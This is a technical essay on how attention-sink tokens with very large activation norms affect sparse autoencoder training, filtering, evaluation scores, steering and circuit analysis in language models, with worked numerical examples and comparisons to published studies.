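The sink raises the mean and the root-mean-square so much that its norm falls below the threshold for detecting it. A larger norm wouldn't fix this, because a sink with a norm of 30,000 would raise the root-mean-square threshold to about 94,900.

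More generally, suppose *m* of *n* tokens are sinks with norm *S*. The root-mean-square norm is then at least S√(m/n), so a threshold of *t* times that value can be below *S* only if

$$\frac{m}{n} < \frac{1}{t^2}.$$

For *t* = 10, a root-mean-square filter works only if fewer than one token in 100 is a sink, however large the sinks' norms are. By the same argument, a filter based on the mean works only if fewer than one token in 10 is a sink. The median stays close to the norm of an ordinary token until almost half of the tokens are sinks.

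The root-mean-square would still work for sequences of 1,024 tokens with one sink each, where the earlier norms of 1 and 100 give a threshold of 32.8. But it fails on 64-token sequences, where the threshold is 125, above the sink's norm, and on 128-token sequences with three such sinks. Since the median takes almost no computation, there is little reason to use anything else.

The median should cover many sequences rather than one. In Gu and colleagues' texts of a single repeated token, every position has massive activations, so the median within such a text is a sink's norm and the filter drops nothing. Each layer also needs its own median, because norms differ between layers.

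The researcher has to filter out sink tokens before computing the scaling constant and any starting value for the decoder bias. In the running example, if the researcher computed a root-mean-square constant first and dropped the sinks afterwards, the activation vectors of ordinary tokens would be 3.28 times too short, even though the SAE never trains on a sink.

Some sinks fall below the threshold. The first tokens in Gemma-2-2b have norms about 14 times those of ordinary tokens, so *t* = 10 catches them but *t* = 15 doesn't. The late sinks that Wong and colleagues located by attention had norms at least ten times the average, so the weakest are right at the *t* = 10 threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, the weaker pair of massive values (802 and 477) gives a norm of 933, about 40 times an ordinary one, which either setting would catch. The filter finds no sinks before the massive activations appear or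 after late blocks cancel them, and few in models whose normalisation keeps sink norms small.

These misses are harmless if the filter is meant to protect SAE training, because a sink with an ordinary norm can't dominate the loss or the scaling constant. But if the filter is meant to remove tokens that carry little information about the text, the norm is a poor guide in those layers and models.

The opposite error is to remove high-norm tokens that carry meaning. In the list above, *t* = 2 gives a threshold of 43 and also removes the token with norm 60. Naihin and Stambler's standard SAE scored 3.5 points higher on sentiment classification than their version that depends less on norm, the only one of eight tasks where it did better. They consider this consistent with norm carrying information about sentiment. This is a reason to avoid a low multiple, but it has little bearing on *t* = 10,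 which removes only the most extreme tokens.

A researcher can check the threshold *t* by listing the dropped tokens. If nearly all of them are first tokens, full stops and line breaks, the filter is probably working. If many are ordinary words in the middle of sentences, *t* is probably too low. A histogram of norms also helps. In models with strong sinks, it should show a wide empty gap between sink tokens and the rest, and any threshold inside that gap gives the same result.

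### Massive coordinates and attention received

The norm filter ignores direction, which the massive-coordinate filter can use to tell a weak sink from a long ordinary token. For a model whose massive coordinates *C* are known, it computes the share of the squared norm that lies in them:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} x_i^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Suppose two tokens each have norm 60 and *C* contains two coordinates. If the first token's values at those coordinates are 50 and 30, they account for 3,400/3,600, or 94%, of its squared norm, and the token is very likely a sink. If the second token's values are 3 and 2, the share is 0.4%.

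The coordinates differ between models, so the researcher first has to find them, for instance by running a few texts through the model and checking which coordinates have the largest values on the first token. A threshold on the values themselves is riskier than one on their share, as the looser test on Qwen2.5-Omni showed.

Wong and colleagues also use direction, treating a token as a sink if its activation has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the BOS token. If a sink's remainder is as long as an ordinary token's activation, this rule can find sinks as little as about three times as long as ordinary activations, which a norm filter with *t* = 10 would miss. The rule misses sinks that point in a different direction, though there is little evidence that such sinks exist. For a model without a BOS token, the reference can be the average first-token activation.

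Filtering by attention received is closest to the definition of an attention sink, because it doesn't require a large norm or a known direction. The filter computes each token's sink rate as above and drops tokens with high rates. The attention a token receives should be averaged over the tokens that can attend to it. A total would be biased toward early tokens, because in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the token at position 1,000 can receive attention from only 25, including itself.

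This filter also takes the most memory and compute. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a 1,024-token sequence has about 537 million attention weights, 128 times as many numbers as the residual stream at one layer. Fast attention code usually doesn't store these weights, so the researcher has to run a slower version.

The attention filter's errors are a bigger problem than the compute it needs. A token that many heads attend to for its content can exceed the threshold, and dropping it loses information. The filter would also keep all the activations with very large norms in the repeated-token texts, because attention there is spread too evenly for the first position to count as a sink. Since the norm is what harms SAE training, attention seems more useful for checking a faster filter on a small sample than for filtering the whole dataset.

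### What released suites and libraries do

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes activations from BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. He, Shu and colleagues trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B for *Llama Scope* (2024). They cut each document to 1,024 tokens, put a begin-of-text token in front, and excluded the activations of begin-of-text and end-of-text tokens. (Li and colleagues list Llama Scope among the projects that pack documents into blocks, which doesn't fit this description.) Because every Llama Scope sequence starts with the begin-of-text token, excluding it also removes the first-position sink, but neither project's rule would remove a sink on a full stop.

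SAEBench is a set of benchmarks for SAEs and has a widely used training recipe. Naihin and Stambler's summary of the recipe covers the sparsity rule, optimiser, auxiliary loss and starting values, but no token filter. The README for *dictionary_learning*, Marks, Karvonen and Mueller's library for training SAEs, describes how the library stores and shuffles activations. It doesn't mention a filter either, though it may not list every option in the code. It recommends scaling activations to a mean squared norm of 1, which makes settings easier to reuse across layers and models, but the running example showed that this kind of scaling is the most sensitive to sinks. The README's example uses Pythia-70M, where a BOS filter would remove nothing.

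| Suite or library | Rule | Threshold | Reason given with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Drop BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens | None needed | Not stated |
| Llama Scope | Drop begin-of-text and end-of-text tokens | None needed | Not stated |
| SAEBench recipe, as summarised by Naihin and Stambler | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *dictionary_learning*, README | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
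| Li and colleagues, using the SAELens library | Keep special tokens | None needed | To match the model's fine-tuning data |

These rules are hard to transfer to other models because the reasons for them are missing. For example, applying the "drop BOS" rule from *Gemma Scope* to a Qwen model doesn't protect against sinks. Qwen-Scope, a suite for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, has to deal with this problem. According to the summary *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, its SAEs cover the residual stream layer by layer and keep the top 50 or 100 latents. This design doesn't by itself stop a sink from dominating the loss.

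### Using a filtered SAE

Researchers often test an SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and letting the model continue. A filtered SAE has never trained on sink activations, so the test should leave them as they are. If *S* is the set of tokens that the filter drops, the model continues with

$$x'_t = \begin{cases} x_t & \text{if } t \in S, \\ \hat{x}_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

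The SAE has not been trained to reconstruct a vector of norm 100 along *u*, so its output could be far too short, far too long or in the wrong direction. LLaMA2-7B collapsed when Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed four of its massive activations, which suggests that one bad reconstruction could do severe damage. Every later token attends to the sink, so the loss could rise across the whole text even if the SAE reconstructs all the ordinary tokens well.

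Naihin and Stambler may have measured something like this. On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, their standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs, with an FVE of −184. Over all tokens, they report an FVE of 0.77. The two FVEs can't both be plain averages over the same data, because errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would push the overall figure far below zero. The difference would make sense if the first figure included a few sinks that the second left out, or if the overall figure was calculated in a way that limits the influence of extreme tokens.

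Passing a BOS token's activation through unchanged doesn't inflate the SAE's score, because that activation is the same in every prompt and contains nothing about the text. When the sink is an ordinary first word or a full stop, its activation does contain some information about the text, which the model then receives without the SAE having reconstructed it. A stricter test would replace each such activation with the average sink activation at that layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that replacing LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations with their averages had little effect on performance, but they left the other coordinates unchanged, so replacing the whole vector may reduce performance more.

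The filter must use the same settings after training as before. For a norm filter, this means saving the threshold as a number, since a short prompt may not give a reliable median norm. *Llama Scope* and *Gemma Scope* adjust the SAE's weights after training so that it accepts unscaled activations, and the threshold for such an SAE must also be based on unscaled norms.

Researchers should also exclude sink tokens from the lists of passages they use to name latents. Suppose a latent's encoder row has length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with *u*. A sink of norm 100 then gives the latent an input of 5 before any bias, while an ordinary token of norm 1 can give it at most 1. First tokens would fill the top of that latent's list, whatever the latent responds to in ordinary text.

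## How filtering changes the dictionary, its scores and its uses

No published experiment seems to train the same SAE twice, once with sink tokens and once without. The test would take few resources. A researcher would fix the model, layer, dictionary size, sparsity rule, random seed and training text, filter out sink tokens in only one run, and score both dictionaries on the same ordinary tokens. The text has to stay fixed because changing it tends to alter a dictionary even more than changing the seed does.

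The available evidence comes from experiments that changed something other than filtering. The closest is *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which removed one direction from every activation instead of removing the sink tokens. The next closest is Li and colleagues' work on chat models, which changed how the training text is split and therefore how often sinks appear in the SAE's training data. Studies of over-represented early tokens, latents that are active on many tokens, and shared offsets are less direct, and applying them to filtering requires a further inference.

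### Agreement between runs

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. A few very long vectors pointing the same way can turn PC1 towards them. With one sink of norm 100 per 1,024 tokens and ordinary norms of 1, PC1 is practically the sink's direction *u* and holds about 91% of the variance. Delisle and Tan report that PC1 holds up to 99.9%. Sinks alone would produce that figure if their norm were about 1,000 times the ordinary norm, or about 360 times in 128-token sequences.

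They trained SAEs on activations without the PC1 component, then added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, two runs shared 73–99.5% of their 50 most important latents, up from 4–39.5%. At the same TopK sparsity, the new SAEs also degraded the language model up to 44% less and had up to 33.9% less error on the content of the activations.

The runs differed because a single direction has no unique sparse decomposition. One latent with direction *u* and value 100 reconstructs 100*u*. Two latents with directions 0.8*u* + 0.6*v* and 0.8*u* − 0.6*v*, each with value 62.5, also reconstruct it, where *v* is any unit vector perpendicular to *u*. Each run can learn a different *v*.

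One latent is enough to represent a sink, as estimated earlier, but per-token TopK still gives the sink *k* slots, and leaving some empty would not lower the loss. Extra latents increase the penalty under L1 and take slots from other tokens under BatchTopK, so both methods should favour using a single latent.

Sinks don't explain all of the disagreement. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, but about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents had no match either. The large components along PC1 mostly distort the ranking by importance, which is a problem because researchers usually look at the top-ranked latents first.

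A token filter should help in a similar way, since it also removes the long component from the training data. Unlike filtering, removing PC1 also means the SAE doesn't have to reconstruct ordinary tokens' components along that direction, which may account for some of the 33.9% and 44%. It also leaves the rest of each sink token's activation in the data, and this remainder can still be several times as long as an ordinary activation. I expect filtering to give much of the gain in agreement, but I am less sure about the gain in reconstruction.

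### Latents for the sink and for position

Filtering removes the training signal for latents that respond only to the sink, such as the one labelled on Neuronpedia as the beginning of a text. A BOS filter still leaves the next most repetitive activations, which come from short token sequences starting with BOS. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) points out that these sequences are heavily over-represented in SAE training, which biases the SAE towards reconstructing them.

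Because attention is causal, an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so every text that opens with "The" produces the same activation at the second position. A run on 500 million tokens in 1,024-token sequences contains about 488,000 sequences, each with an identical BOS activation. If 1% of the texts open with "The", there are also about 4,900 identical copies of that second-position activation. A latent that memorises it reduces the loss on every copy, while the same word in the middle of a text has a different activation each time. These second-position activations usually have ordinary norms, so a norm filter keeps them, and removing them requires a filter that drops the first few positions.

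In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that track position in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They projected activations from 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens onto latents' decoder directions and computed the rank correlation of each projection with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. They counted a latent as a position latent if one of these correlations exceeded 0.4 in magnitude. Latents that track distance from the start of the input appeared throughout the model, while those that track position within a sentence or paragraph appeared mostly before layer 10.

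Gemma Scope excludes BOS activations from training, so these latents can't have been learned to reconstruct the BOS sink. They represent how far ordinary tokens are from a boundary, and filtering leaves that information in the data.

### Latents active on many tokens

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. A sink latent that fires only on the first token of each 1,024-token sequence is active on about 0.1% of tokens, so it is not dense by this definition, however large its activations are. Removing it would hardly change a count of dense latents.

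Their main experiment tested whether dense latents are an artefact of training. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had virtually no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE did have dense latents. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents therefore reflect directions present in the activations of many tokens, so dropping one token in a thousand can't remove them.

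Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Latent values can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a line along which tokens fall on both sides of zero. One latent is enough for the sink, because its coefficient *c* is always positive.

The sink may still be involved in a few dense latents. At layer 25, 0.4% of latents put more than 0.2 of their encoder norm, on the paper's measure, into the ten directions to which the output layer responds most weakly. Three quarters of these latents are dense, and those make up 40% of the dense latents in that SAE. One of them has a strong effect on the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out the probabilities are), and the effect shrinks if the final RMSNorm's scaling is held fixed. Others have no visible effect. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues speculate that these might carry an attention-sink signal, since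 Cancedda had located that signal in the same weak part of the output layer, but they didn't test this.

### The decoder bias and dead latents

Filtering should barely change the decoder bias when sequences are long and the SAE has learned the sink. The reported number of dead latents is harder to interpret, because a filter can raise it without making the dictionary worse.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio γ that Simon and colleagues use (mean divided by spread) predicted the share of latents dead at initialisation, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for TopK SAEs and 0.82 for ReLU SAEs. If ordinary tokens have norm 1 and share an offset of length 0.95, leaving a spread of 0.31, then γ is about 3.0 and their formula predicts that 8% of latents are dead. Adding one sink of norm 100 per 1,024 tokens raises the spread to 3.1 and lowers γ to 0.30, at which the formula predicts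 no dead latents.

The same 8% of latents still receive a negative input on every ordinary token, but about half of them activate on the sink and therefore count as alive. In this example, filtering out the sink would raise the measured dead share from about 4% to 8% without changing the number of latents that activate on ordinary text.

Subtracting the mean activation of the ordinary tokens fixes this problem. Simon and colleagues report that mean subtraction eliminated this kind of feature death in every model they tested. It removes the shared offset, which filtering leaves in place, so a researcher may well need to do both.

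### What the experiments on chat data measure

Li and colleagues call their training method FAST. They trained SAEs on seven Llama and Qwen chat models with 40.96 million tokens each and compared three kinds of training data: general text packed into 2,048-token blocks, chat conversations packed into such blocks, and the same conversations run through the model one at a time, which is FAST. The log-scaled errors of 0.65 and 5.20 given earlier, which the paper's abstract presents as general results, are for special tokens only. They come from a standard L1 SAE with 28,672 latents at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

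| Training data | Log₂ error, special tokens | Log₂ error, all tokens | Error, special tokens | Error, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed general text | 5.1985 | 2.0024 | 36.7 | 4.01 |
| Packed conversations | 1.5093 | 1.4749 | 2.85 | 2.78 |
| Separate conversations (FAST) | 0.6468 | 1.3892 | 1.57 | 2.62 |

The last two columns give the errors without the logarithm. On special tokens, FAST's error is 23 times smaller than that of the SAE trained on packed general text. On all tokens, it is only 6% smaller than that of the SAE trained on packed conversations. The second comparison is fairer because both SAEs were trained on the same text.

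These results do not test a token filter. The three SAEs differ in their training text and how it is packed, and FAST probably trains on more sinks than the other two. A packed block has one first position per 2,048 tokens, and the token there usually comes from the middle of a conversation. FAST has one per conversation, and 96.6% of its conversations have 2,048 tokens or fewer. In Qwen models, the first token of a conversation is always the special marker that opens a turn. The FAST SAE therefore trains on far more examples of the exact sink activation that appears in tests on separate conversations.

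Results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at layer 14 suggest how much this could matter. With the smaller standard SAE, undoing the logarithm gives an error on special tokens of 7.76 for packed conversations and 0.42 for FAST. On all tokens, the errors are 1.02 and 0.94. If special tokens make up about 1.1% of a conversation, they account for the whole difference between 1.02 and 0.94. If they make up more than that, the packed SAE is actually better on the other tokens. (This treats the share as equal in all conversations, so it is only a rough guide.)

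Two other results fit the same reading. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 21.1% of the latents trained on packed general text and 16.6% of those trained on packed conversations reached values above 10, compared with 1.0% under FAST. Li and colleagues interpret this as numerical instability, but one would also expect it if many latents respond to a very long activation that was rare in the SAE's training data. When SAE reconstructions replaced the activations at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model's loss rose by 40–51% with the SAEs trained on packed data and changed by at most 0.15% with FAST. One badly reconstructed sink could cause such a rise.

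The pattern doesn't always hold. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also has sinks, but at most one latent in each of its three SAEs went above 10. The SAE trained on packed conversations at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the loss by only 0.36%.

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that unrelated text earlier in a block adds noise to the gradient. To test it, they put 512 random tokens in front of each conversation and measured the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average gradient divided by its variance. At step 10, the prefix lowered this ratio from 0.50 to 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B. The test rules out a difference in the conversations as the cause, but the prefix also moves the sink away from the opening marker.

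Sinks could affect this ratio directly. Suppose a batch contains λ sinks on average, distributed at random, and each contributes the same large gradient *G*, which outweighs everything else. The average gradient is λG and its variance is λ‖G‖², so the ratio is

$$\frac{\lambda^2\|G\|^2}{\lambda\|G\|^2} = \lambda.$$

More sinks per batch would therefore make the gradient look cleaner, even if the extra signal was only about the sink. Measuring the ratio again without first tokens would distinguish between the two explanations.

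### How a sink inflates variance explained

Let *s* be the sink's share of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs the sink perfectly, the fraction of variance explained over all tokens is

$$\mathrm{FVE}_{all} = s + (1 - s)\,\mathrm{FVE}_{ordinary}.$$

With one sink of norm 100 per 1,024 tokens, *s* is 0.907, and even an SAE that explains nothing about ordinary tokens gets a score above 90%:

| FVE on ordinary tokens | FVE on all tokens |
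|---|---|
| 0% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 95.4% |
| 77% | 97.9% |
| 90% | 99.1% |

Scores from useless to very good now span fewer than nine points. At the norm ratio measured for Qwen2.5-3B, a score of 77% on ordinary tokens becomes 94%. At Gemma-2-2b's ratio, it becomes 81%, a much milder distortion.

Delisle and Tan give a real example of a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Both figures can be right only if at most 0.12% of the variance lay outside PC1, since 33% of 0.12% is 0.04%, the share of total variance left unexplained.

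Filtering can therefore lower the score while it improves the dictionary. Suppose a filter raises the FVE on ordinary tokens from 77% to 80%, and the filtered SAE outputs zero when it does receive a sink:

| SAE | Scored on ordinary tokens | Scored on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with sinks | 77% | 97.9% |
| Trained without sinks | 80% | 7.3% |

Scoring each SAE on the kind of data it was trained on gives 97.9% and 80%, so the filter seems to have lowered the score by 18 points. If both are scored on all tokens, the filter seems to have ruined the SAE. Only the first column gives a fair comparison, and there the filter raised the score by three points. The average L0 and the model's loss with reconstructions in place also depend on which tokens are counted, so reports should state which tokens each figure covers.

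Even a fair reconstruction score doesn't show that the latents are right. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic data from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average. A trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features as its directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE did better by mixing features that tend to occur together into single latents, which makes the latents harder to interpret.

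In BatchTopK, as Naihin and Stambler note, tokens with large norms take slots regardless of their content. If sinks take 10% of the slots, ordinary tokens have an average L0 of 72 instead of 80. In a small synthetic test without sinks, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution for five features and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the correct 2, also a 10% reduction. Four of the five latents picked up a component of the feature that the fifth represented. A real language model has no known correct L0, so this doesn't establish that a sink causes the same damage. Even so, comparisons of filtered and unfiltered BatchTopK SAEs should match the L0 on ordinary tokens, not the nominal *k*.

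Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a score that sinks affect much less. To compute it, they rank the projections of all activations in a batch onto all decoder directions and take the value at rank *n* times the batch size. Lower values suggest cleaner latents. Half of a sink's projections are positive, so one sink per 1,024 tokens adds at most about 16 large values per token in a dictionary of 32,768 latents. This shifts the rank by 0.1% when *n* is around 16,000 but by 16% when *n* is 100, so a researcher who keeps the sinks should choose a large *n*.

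### Naming latents and averaging them

First tokens can fill a latent's list of top activations, and automated scoring may not detect this. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to score each latent from 1 to 5 on its five strongest contexts, where 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of FAST's latents scored 4 or 5, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for the packed versions. A latent whose five strongest activations all fall on the opening marker could score 5, even if it responds to legal terms everywhere else. First tokens could also lower scores if the five openings are unrelated and GPT-4o finds no pattern. The published percentages don't separate these cases, but it would be easy to repeat the scoring without first tokens.

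Averages over positions have the same weakness. Suppose a latent's activation is 0.3 on 1% of ordinary tokens and 5 on the first token. In a 1,024-token text, the first token supplies 62% of the latent's average activation. In a 20-token prompt it supplies about 99%, so ranking latents by average activation on short prompts mostly ranks them by their response to the sink.

Averaging raw activations can go wrong even when the sink is identical in every prompt. A common way to find a steering direction is to average the activations over one set of prompts and subtract the average over another. If the prompts in the first set have 20 tokens and those in the second have 25, a sink of norm 100 contributes

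$$\left(\frac{100}{20} - \frac{100}{25}\right)u = 1u$$

to the difference. This is as long as a whole ordinary activation, and it reflects nothing but prompt length. Leaving the first token out of both averages removes it.

### Steering at a sink

A steering vector rotates a sink's activation much less than an ordinary token's. If a researcher adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the existing activation, an ordinary token's activation of norm 1 rotates by 79 degrees, while a sink's activation of norm 100 rotates by less than 3 degrees. Skipping the sink therefore makes little difference in most steering experiments.

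Steering along the sink's own direction is riskier. Adding 5*u* to an ordinary token orthogonal to *u* gives it a cosine of 0.98 with the sink. Later heads may then attend to it as another sink, and steering every position gives every ordinary token roughly the sink's direction. Setting a sink latent to zero on the sink removes the large component that the model depends on. Filtering sinks out of the SAE's training data makes this mistake less likely, because a sink latent would no longer reduce the training loss.

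Li and colleagues' steering experiment may have had this problem. For each special token, they used 1,000 conversations to find the latent with the highest maximum activation on that token. They then added the latent's decoder direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the reconstruction. Strengths of 15 to 50 made the answers more engaging and relevant, while strengths above 100 led to repetition. They conclude that these latents encode "essential reasoning capabilities".

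The evidence for that is thin, because they judged the outputs on only ten questions. The selection rule is also likely to favour a sink latent, because in Qwen the latent with the highest value on the opening marker probably reconstructs the sink. If so, α controlled how much the other activations resembled a sink. That would fit the repetition at high strengths, but steering too hard in almost any direction can also cause repetition. A useful control would choose the latent by its value on later turn markers, which are special tokens but usually not sinks.

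### Circuits that run through the sink

Much of a model's attention goes to the sink, and a filtered dictionary has no latents for the sink. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) measured attention to the BOS token in GPT-2 over 300 WikiText sequences of 64 tokens. The average share rose after the early layers and stayed high through the later ones. A head that attends to the sink stays idle as a result, so a circuit that explains why it was idle has to include the sink.

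The sink also matters when a head is not idle. Take the bracket-matching head from the beginning, with 100 tokens and a score of 8 for the first one. Let an opening bracket score 6 and the other 98 tokens 0. The bracket receives

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^8 + 98} \approx 12\%$$

of the attention. An analysis that leaves out the sink would put it at 80%.

Filtering affects methods that work from the weights alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, pass each latent's decoder direction through the next layer's normalisation and its query and key matrices. This gives an attention score for every pair of latents, and a softmax over all latents turns the scores into simulated attention. They call a latent a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten latents that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their simulated attention on average. They checked this on real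 text by setting latents to zero. The median effect on attention was 9 to 37 times that of comparable latents for key hubs, and 43 to 2,161 times for latents that concentrate their own attention on a few keys.

These tests show that the method finds latents that matter for attention. The simulated percentages are less reliable if the dictionary has no latent for the sink, because the softmax then leaves out what is often the largest competing score. The sink may also help explain why Liu and Deng find negative average scores between latents in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They correctly note that only differences between scores matter to a softmax, but those include differences from the sink's score. If the sink scores around zero and ordinary pairs score well below it, the head attends mostly to the sink unless a particular pair scores unusually high. Sun, Chen and colleagues found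 this arrangement of scores in LLaMA2-7B.

A researcher with a filtered dictionary can put the sink back into the circuit as a single node. In a model with a BOS token, the node's key and value are constant in each head, apart from the rotation that encodes position, so the node needs no latents. The analysis can still show which latents on later tokens move attention towards the node or away from it. For sinks on full stops or ordinary first words, the average sink activation is a reasonable substitute. In the sparse-attention version of GPT-2 from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, attention to the BOS token is close to zero from layer 5 onwards, so circuits in those layers would hardly need the node.

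## Ways to keep sink tokens and limit the effect of their norm

A researcher who wants a single dictionary to cover all tokens has to keep sinks in the training data, but can limit the effect of their norm in the input, the latents' values, the reconstruction or the encoder's score. The examples below again use sequences with one sink of norm 100 and 1,023 ordinary tokens of norm 1.

### Scaling every input to unit norm

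The simplest method gives every activation the same length. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024) first subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates, m(x), from each coordinate and then divides by the length of the result:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x - m(x)\mathbf{1}}{\|x - m(x)\mathbf{1}\|}.$$

The SAE's input and reconstruction target are both x̄. Subtracting the mean hardly changes a sink token's activation. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive coordinates have opposite signs, so together they contribute only about 0.26 to the mean over 4,096 coordinates.

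Scaling reduces the sink's share of the squared norm from 91% to 0.1%. It matters even more with the 64-token contexts that Gao and colleagues used, where a sink of norm 100 would hold 99.4% of the squared norm without scaling and 1.6% with it. Scaling also stops the sink from taking extra slots under BatchTopK and from inflating the FVE. An SAE that explains 77% of the variance of ordinary tokens has an FVE of 77.02% over all tokens with scaling, compared with 97.9% without it.

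The scaled sinks still form a tight cluster. If their remainders are 5% as long as the fixed part and at right angles to each other, two of them are 0.07 apart, whereas two unrelated ordinary tokens are 1.41 apart. A latent for this cluster reduces the squared error by about 1 per sequence, compared with 0.9 for the useful latent from the earlier example. Training therefore still favors a sink latent, but that latent now reduces the error by about as much as any other good one, instead of 11,000 times as much. In 64-token contexts, it would still reduce the error by about 18 times as much as the useful latent.

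Scaling causes a problem for sinks on ordinary words. To put a reconstruction back into the model, the researcher multiplies it by the original norm, which turns an error of length 0.05 on a scaled sink into one of length 5. That is as long as the remainder, which holds the information left about the word. The error has little effect on the middle blocks, but once the late blocks cancel the fixed part, it is about as large as what remains, and the model could predict the second word badly. In a model with a BOS token, the remainder never varies, so the SAE can learn it exactly.

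Dividing by the norm also preserves an effect that deleting the massive coordinates would lose. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that outliers serve to rescale the other coordinates, because RMSNorm divides by a length that the outliers dominate. For example, if a token has content of length 1 and an outlier of 3, its content has length 0.32 after division by the norm. The next block and an SAE with unit-norm inputs both receive the content in that proportion.

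### Limiting the latents' values

The normalized SAE, despite its name, leaves the input alone and limits the latents instead:

$$f(x) = \tanh\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc} + \epsilon)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}f(x).$$

Each latent lies between 0 and 1, and decoder directions can have any length. The random noise ε prevents the SAE from reducing the L1 penalty by using tiny latent values and very long decoder directions, because the noise would obscure such small values. The design also multiplies the penalty by the square of the layer's mean norm, so that one setting works for layers with different norms.

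This solves a problem between layers but does little about sinks within a layer. The L1 penalty no longer shrinks the sink's reconstruction, because it penalizes a latent with a decoder direction of length 100 no more than one with length 1. But the loss still uses the original activations, so the sink still accounts for 91% of the loss at the start. The encoder also multiplies its weights by the full sink vector. With random encoder rows of length 1, a typical input to a latent is about 1.56 in magnitude, and tanh(1.56) is 0.92, so many latents start near their maximum on the sink. A latent at its maximum doesn't change with the sink's length, so if *c* rises by 5%, the reconstruction stays the same and the error has length 5.

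### Reading activations after the normalisation layer

A researcher can also record activations just after an RMSNorm, where a block receives them. A sink activation with direction *u* then becomes approximately

$$y_{sink} \approx \sqrt{d}\,(u \odot g),$$

where *g* is the learned gain. The division by the norm works like unit-norm scaling. The gain can do more, because a small value on the massive coordinates nearly deletes the sink's fixed part.

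The Bird-MAE case mentioned earlier shows how much the gain matters. Bird-MAE is a vision transformer for birdsong recordings. The OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* reports that about 80% of the latents in TopK SAEs trained on its residual stream were dead from the start. The researcher compared 300,000 activations with the same number from DINOv3, an image model known to have well-behaved activations. In Bird-MAE, coordinate 296 of 1,024 was always between about 2,550 and 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The first feed-forward block produced the large value, and no later block removed it.

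Every token had this value, so it was a shared offset and not a sink. The formula from Simon and colleagues predicts that at most half of the latents die from such an offset, since half of all random directions point towards it. TopK probably accounts for the other dead latents, because it selects almost the same latents for every token.

Recording activations after the normalisation in front of the feed-forward block fixed the problem because the learned gain on coordinate 296 was close to zero. Dividing by the norm alone would not have been enough, since it would have left that coordinate near √1,024 = 32 and the others below about 0.1.

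In GPT-2 small, the gain doesn't help in this way. The post *the curious case of the bos token* found that normalisation before attention doesn't change the shape of the distribution. Coordinate 447 is still about 30 afterwards, while √768 is about 28, so the BOS token's normalised vector still lies almost entirely along that coordinate. This is expected before an attention block, which needs the massive coordinates for the sink's key. A feed-forward block doesn't need them, but even there the gain can make the sink's vector longer than those of other tokens, as in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B.

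Checking *g* at the massive coordinates therefore helps in choosing where to record. A dictionary trained on activations recorded after the gain is applied describes the input of one block, and its reconstructions should be used there. Returning them to the residual stream requires dividing by the gain, so a gain of 0.01 makes the error on that coordinate a hundred times larger.

### A lookup table for tokens

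*Tokenized SAEs* adds a stored vector for each item in the vocabulary to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t),$$

where *t* is the current token. The latents then only have to reconstruct what the context adds. The table was designed for frequent tokens and short phrases, which take up many latents in ordinary SAEs. It starts from the activation of each token placed directly after BOS, multiplied by 0.5, and training then adjusts it.

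On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active latents. In layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. In Pythia-1.4B, after a short training run of 70 million tokens, they reduced the relative rise in the model's loss from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12 and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. The table adds 3–5% to training time and roughly doubles the SAE's memory. None of these scores is broken down by sink and non-sink tokens.

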